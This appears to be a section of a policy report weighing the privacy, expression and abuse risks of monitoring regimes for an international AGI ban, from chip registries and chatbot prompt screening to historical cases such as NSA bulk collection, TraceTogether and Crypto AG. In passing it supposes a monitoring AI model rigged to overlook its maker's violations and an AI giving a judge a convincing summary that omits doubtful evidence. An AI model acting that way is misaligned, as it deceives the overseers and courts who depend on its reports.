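| What the monitor watches | Whom it affects | Rights and interests most at stake |
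|---|---|---|
| Over a thousand large data centers | Operators, and customers whose data is on the machines | Customers' privacy, trade secrets |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Companies, universities, hospitals, a few individuals | Protection from search, property |
| Researchers' work and devices | Tens of thousands of people | Privacy, expression, scientific freedom |
| Questions that people ask AI models | Hundreds of millions of people | Privacy, expression |
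| Gaming computers | Hundreds of millions of households | All of these, inside the home |

### From data centers to home computers

The largest cloud and internet companies ran 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. The previous quarter's count covered only 21 firms, according to the group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025). Such counts leave out government laboratories and smaller AI companies, and they don't show which sites have many AI chips. Inspectors at these sites would mostly see corporate property, but training data can contain medical records or private messages. Scher and colleagues propose logging and other controls to stop officials who examine this data from disclosing personal information, health records and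 banking data.

Individuals rarely own more than sixteen H100s. To find those who do, governments would require owners to report their chips, and would also read distributors' sales records and interview technicians who build data centers. Some owners would have to move their chips to a declared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A gaming café with fifty Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards in one room would also exceed the limit on computing speed if the authority counted gaming cards as AI chips, because each card has about a third of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision.

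In the United States, an official generally needs a warrant to inspect a business whose owner objects. In 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four industries regulated so heavily that owners can't expect the usual privacy: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection that an owner refuses. A similar condition would make the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline hard to meet, since the government might have to show a judge the secret intelligence behind a foreign accusation.

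Research restrictions would affect fewer people, but much more deeply. Scher's list of ways to check compliance with a research ban includes monitoring software on work devices, phone-free offices, and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. The draft by Scher and colleagues also forbids assisting prohibited research by "teaching" or "publishing", so a lecturer might break the law by explaining a new training method to students.

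Two United Nations covenants protect the rights involved. The first covers privacy and freedom of expression, and the second requires governments to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second, so neither covenant binds both of the countries that would lead the agreement.

Screening the questions people ask AI models would be technically easier than searching for computing clusters, but it would affect far more people. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and it received around 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At that volume, an automatic classifier that flagged one prompt in 100,000 would send 25,000 prompts a day to reviewers. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, so the reviewers would learn a great deal about people who had never heard of restricted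 research.

Home computers would come last. If the limit on undeclared chips had to fall threefold each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would drop from sixteen H100s to a single RTX 4090 after

$$t=\frac{\ln(16\times3)}{\ln 3}\approx 3.5\ \text{years}.$$

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to do so. They use this as an argument for restricting research, because slower progress in algorithms would keep ordinary computers harmless for longer. In effect, they would restrict tens of thousands of researchers to avoid searching hundreds of millions of homes. This trade-off seems reasonable if the research ban works. If it fails, governments will have restricted the researchers and will still have to choose between searching homes and giving up the limit on AI development.

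### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom is the usual source for the claim that total surveillance would be cheap. He writes that if watching one person for a year came to cost about \$140, watching everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about \$1.1 trillion, which was 0.8% of world output at purchasing-power prices, which adjust for cheaper goods and services in poorer countries, but 1.2% at market exchange rates. World output has since grown faster than the population, so watching everyone at the same price per person would now cost close to 1% of output at market rates.

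The \$140 is an assumption about a future price, and Bostrom doesn't claim that anyone could build the system for that much today. The cost would depend heavily on the number of false alarms. If an officer needed ten minutes to review each one, one false alarm per person per year would require about 800,000 full-time officers worldwide. One per person per week would require about 42 million, and at \$20,000 each their wages would use slightly more than three quarters of the budget.

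Bostrom's paper offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. Readers often think he recommends this scheme, probably because his summary says that civilization "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance. He means that civilization would need it for general protection against inventions that let individuals kill millions, and he leaves open whether such inventions exist.

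He does list the dangers. Despots could use better tools of social control to protect themselves from rebellion. A dominant ideology or an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, and people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide behind anonymity. People who thought everything they said was on the record might become guarded and conventional. A world government would reduce useful competition between states, might seem less legitimate than a national one, and could drift away from the public interest. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, political progress might end because nobody could try alternatives that might work better.

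Bostrom also considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if its builders never meant to use it. But he thinks building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a crisis.

His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. Almost everyone condemns destroying a city, but there is no such agreement about training a large AI model, which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year to do. Supporters of an AGI ban would have to win that agreement before using his argument.

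### What earlier surveillance did

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls and had access to data from large internet companies. Researchers then studied whether people had changed their behavior in response.

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after June 2013, depending on the calculation, and the long-term trend turned downward. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries and found that people searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get them into trouble with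 the US government. Neither study could follow individuals, and changes in the news may explain part of the drop.

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of the news. In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) asked 255 people how they would respond to a Facebook post about American airstrikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors online activity. Among people who considered such monitoring justified, the reminder reduced willingness to speak when they thought others disagreed with them. The sample was small, and participants reported what they would do in a hypothetical case. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where surveillance can lead to arrest or worse, and found that surveillance discouraged them from meeting others and taking part in politics.

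Together, these studies make it likely that surveillance causes some self-censorship, but they don't show how much monitoring AI chips would cause. Counting chips would lead few people to stop reading about terrorism. Screening chatbot conversations is much closer to what the studies examined.

Bulk surveillance has also produced less than its supporters promised. In January 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members concluded that the government should end the program. Congress replaced it in 2015 with a narrower version, which cost about \$100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it didn't already have.

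In July 2014, the same board judged a program that collected the messages of selected foreigners outside the country more favorably. This suggests that surveillance works better when investigators already have a reason to choose the target. The finding may not fully apply to AI monitoring, because an AI can search bulk records much better than the analysts of 2013 could. However, a register of chips is closer to the more successful program, since it tracks a specific kind of object that every large AGI project needs.

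There is evidence that surveillance helps autocrats. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright examined 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 of which collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had used significantly more digital repression on average. This is only a correlation, since a government that is strong for other reasons can also afford more cameras. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest, and that places that had bought more of it later saw less unrest. The purchases also helped the companies selling the technology innovate. A dictator might therefore value the monitoring system for reasons unrelated to AGI.

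### Critics and replies

Some critics doubt that a government would use such power for its official purpose. Lobbying by small groups of farmers, for example, leads many governments to keep subsidies that economists consider wasteful. A state that could watch everyone might stay rich and powerful without preventing any disaster, and might even cause one. The Soviet Union had one of the largest secret police forces in the world when it built its illegal germ weapons program. A government that ran the monitoring system could use it to stop everyone else's AGI projects while protecting its own.

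Other critics doubt that many people want to cause a catastrophe. If one person in a million did, as Bostrom supposes, there would be about 8,000 worldwide, and most would lack the skill or patience. This weakens the case for watching everyone, but it matters less for AGI, because most people who try to build it expect it to make them rich or benefit humanity. A ban therefore can't rely on their good intentions. However, people who want money and respect are easier to deter than people willing to die. Prison sentences and a ban on investment would probably stop most AGI developers without constant surveillance.

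Surveillance could also create some of the people it is supposed to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of those who would want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect. He presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, and recommends reducing the influence of totalitarian movements and mapping which technologies are likely to be dangerous before anyone develops them.

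The worst outcome might be a tyranny that never ends. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states have tended to loosen their control after a leader died, and that their people could see that life was better elsewhere. A world government with good surveillance could prevent both. He tentatively estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

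A company or a single state could also secretly take control of the monitor. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020, journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. Only a few companies can build an AI able to judge research, so the monitor would probably run on a model from one of them. That company might learn its rivals' secrets or make the model overlook the company's own violations.

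Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralized chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers, but argue that letting the AI race continue would carry a far greater risk of authoritarianism. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. This argument for a ban is good if superintelligence is coming soon and one group is likely to get it, but much weaker if several companies would reach it together or if it is decades away.

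Supporters of monitoring point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. A regime that covered only large computing clusters would add inspections of business property, which falls far short of watching everyone. Restrictions on AI research are harder to defend by comparison with nuclear policy, because nuclear secrecy has never applied to knowledge that so many people use in ordinary jobs.

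Once AI agents do most AI research, a monitor could watch them instead of people, which raises fewer objections because an agent has no established legal right to privacy. But an agent's records also contain its user's instructions and may include the user's emails and files. The monitor would need to screen these out to avoid watching the user too.

### How monitoring spreads to other uses

In 2020, Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether, which recorded who had been near whom, and said it would use the data only to trace Covid infections. In January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already sought it in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. This was stricter than the earlier law, but it still let the police use data from people who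 had joined because the government promised to use it only for tracing infections.

In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for equipment that intercepted Iraqi military communications, without telling the UN commission in charge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and kept UN weapons inspectors out of the country until November 2002. If inspections of AI data centers were used in the same way, the inspected state would have an excuse to expel the inspectors, and the other members would lose the evidence they need to enforce the ban.

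The monitor would be easy to redirect because a general AI model can search for more than one thing. Once it could read every chatbot conversation to find restricted research, someone could also ask it to find strike organizers. Changing the request might take a few minutes and cost almost nothing. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse such mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

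### How the safeguards could fail

Designers could limit the monitor to reporting violations, as Scher suggests for AI reviews of company code. This would protect trade secrets and private messages as long as nobody changed what counts as a violation. But the MIRI draft lets the technical body change the definition of restricted research. A government with enough influence over that body might stretch the definition to cover tools for encryption or avoiding censorship. Freezing the definition would prevent this, but the ban would then miss new routes to superintelligence.

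If warrants were required, a judge would review the monitor's suspicions. Scher proposes approval by an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, to keep foreign inspectors from overreaching and local officials from protecting their friends. The judge would still depend on what the investigators disclosed. For example, an American court had allowed the NSA's phone records program to check new records automatically only against numbers that met a standard of reasonable suspicion. In early 2009, after almost three years, the government admitted that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the alert list met that standard. An AI could make the problem worse by giving the judge a convincing summary that left out the doubtful evidence.

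Rival governments could share control of the system. Bostrom describes a design in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but treats the likelihood of achieving it as a separate question. The United States and China would have good reason to stop each other from stealing secrets, but less reason to protect each other's dissidents, and they might even trade favors. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political cases, but governments still use its alerts against opponents abroad. In 2018 it deleted a wanted notice for the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa that China had requested about two decades earlier.

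An expiry date would force governments to justify the system again. The American law behind the phone records program was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until it lapsed in March 2020. If the AGI ban itself had an expiry date, a secret project would know how long to wait. It would be safer to leave the ban in force and let individual powers, such as permission to read chatbot conversations, expire unless both governments and their legislatures renewed them.

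Outside auditors could check what officials had asked the monitor and how they had used the answers, but they could do this well only if they saw everything. To protect states' secrets, Scher and colleagues suggest adapting the practices of intelligence agencies, which may not pass on a partner agency's information without its permission. They note that this rule may even restrict sharing with oversight bodies. A government could then hide evidence of its own abuses from auditors by calling it secret intelligence.

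Whistleblowers can expose abuses that auditors never see, as Snowden did. The United States charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since. Baker and colleagues outline ways to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own governments, and the MIRI draft would forbid retaliation against them, their families and close associates. However, the draft covers only people who report violations of the agreement or other activities that seriously risk human extinction. An inspector who revealed that the authority was reading journalists' messages would be protected only if the surveillance also broke the agreement. The drafters could fix this by offering the same protection and asylum to people who report abuse of the monitoring system as to people who report hidden chips.
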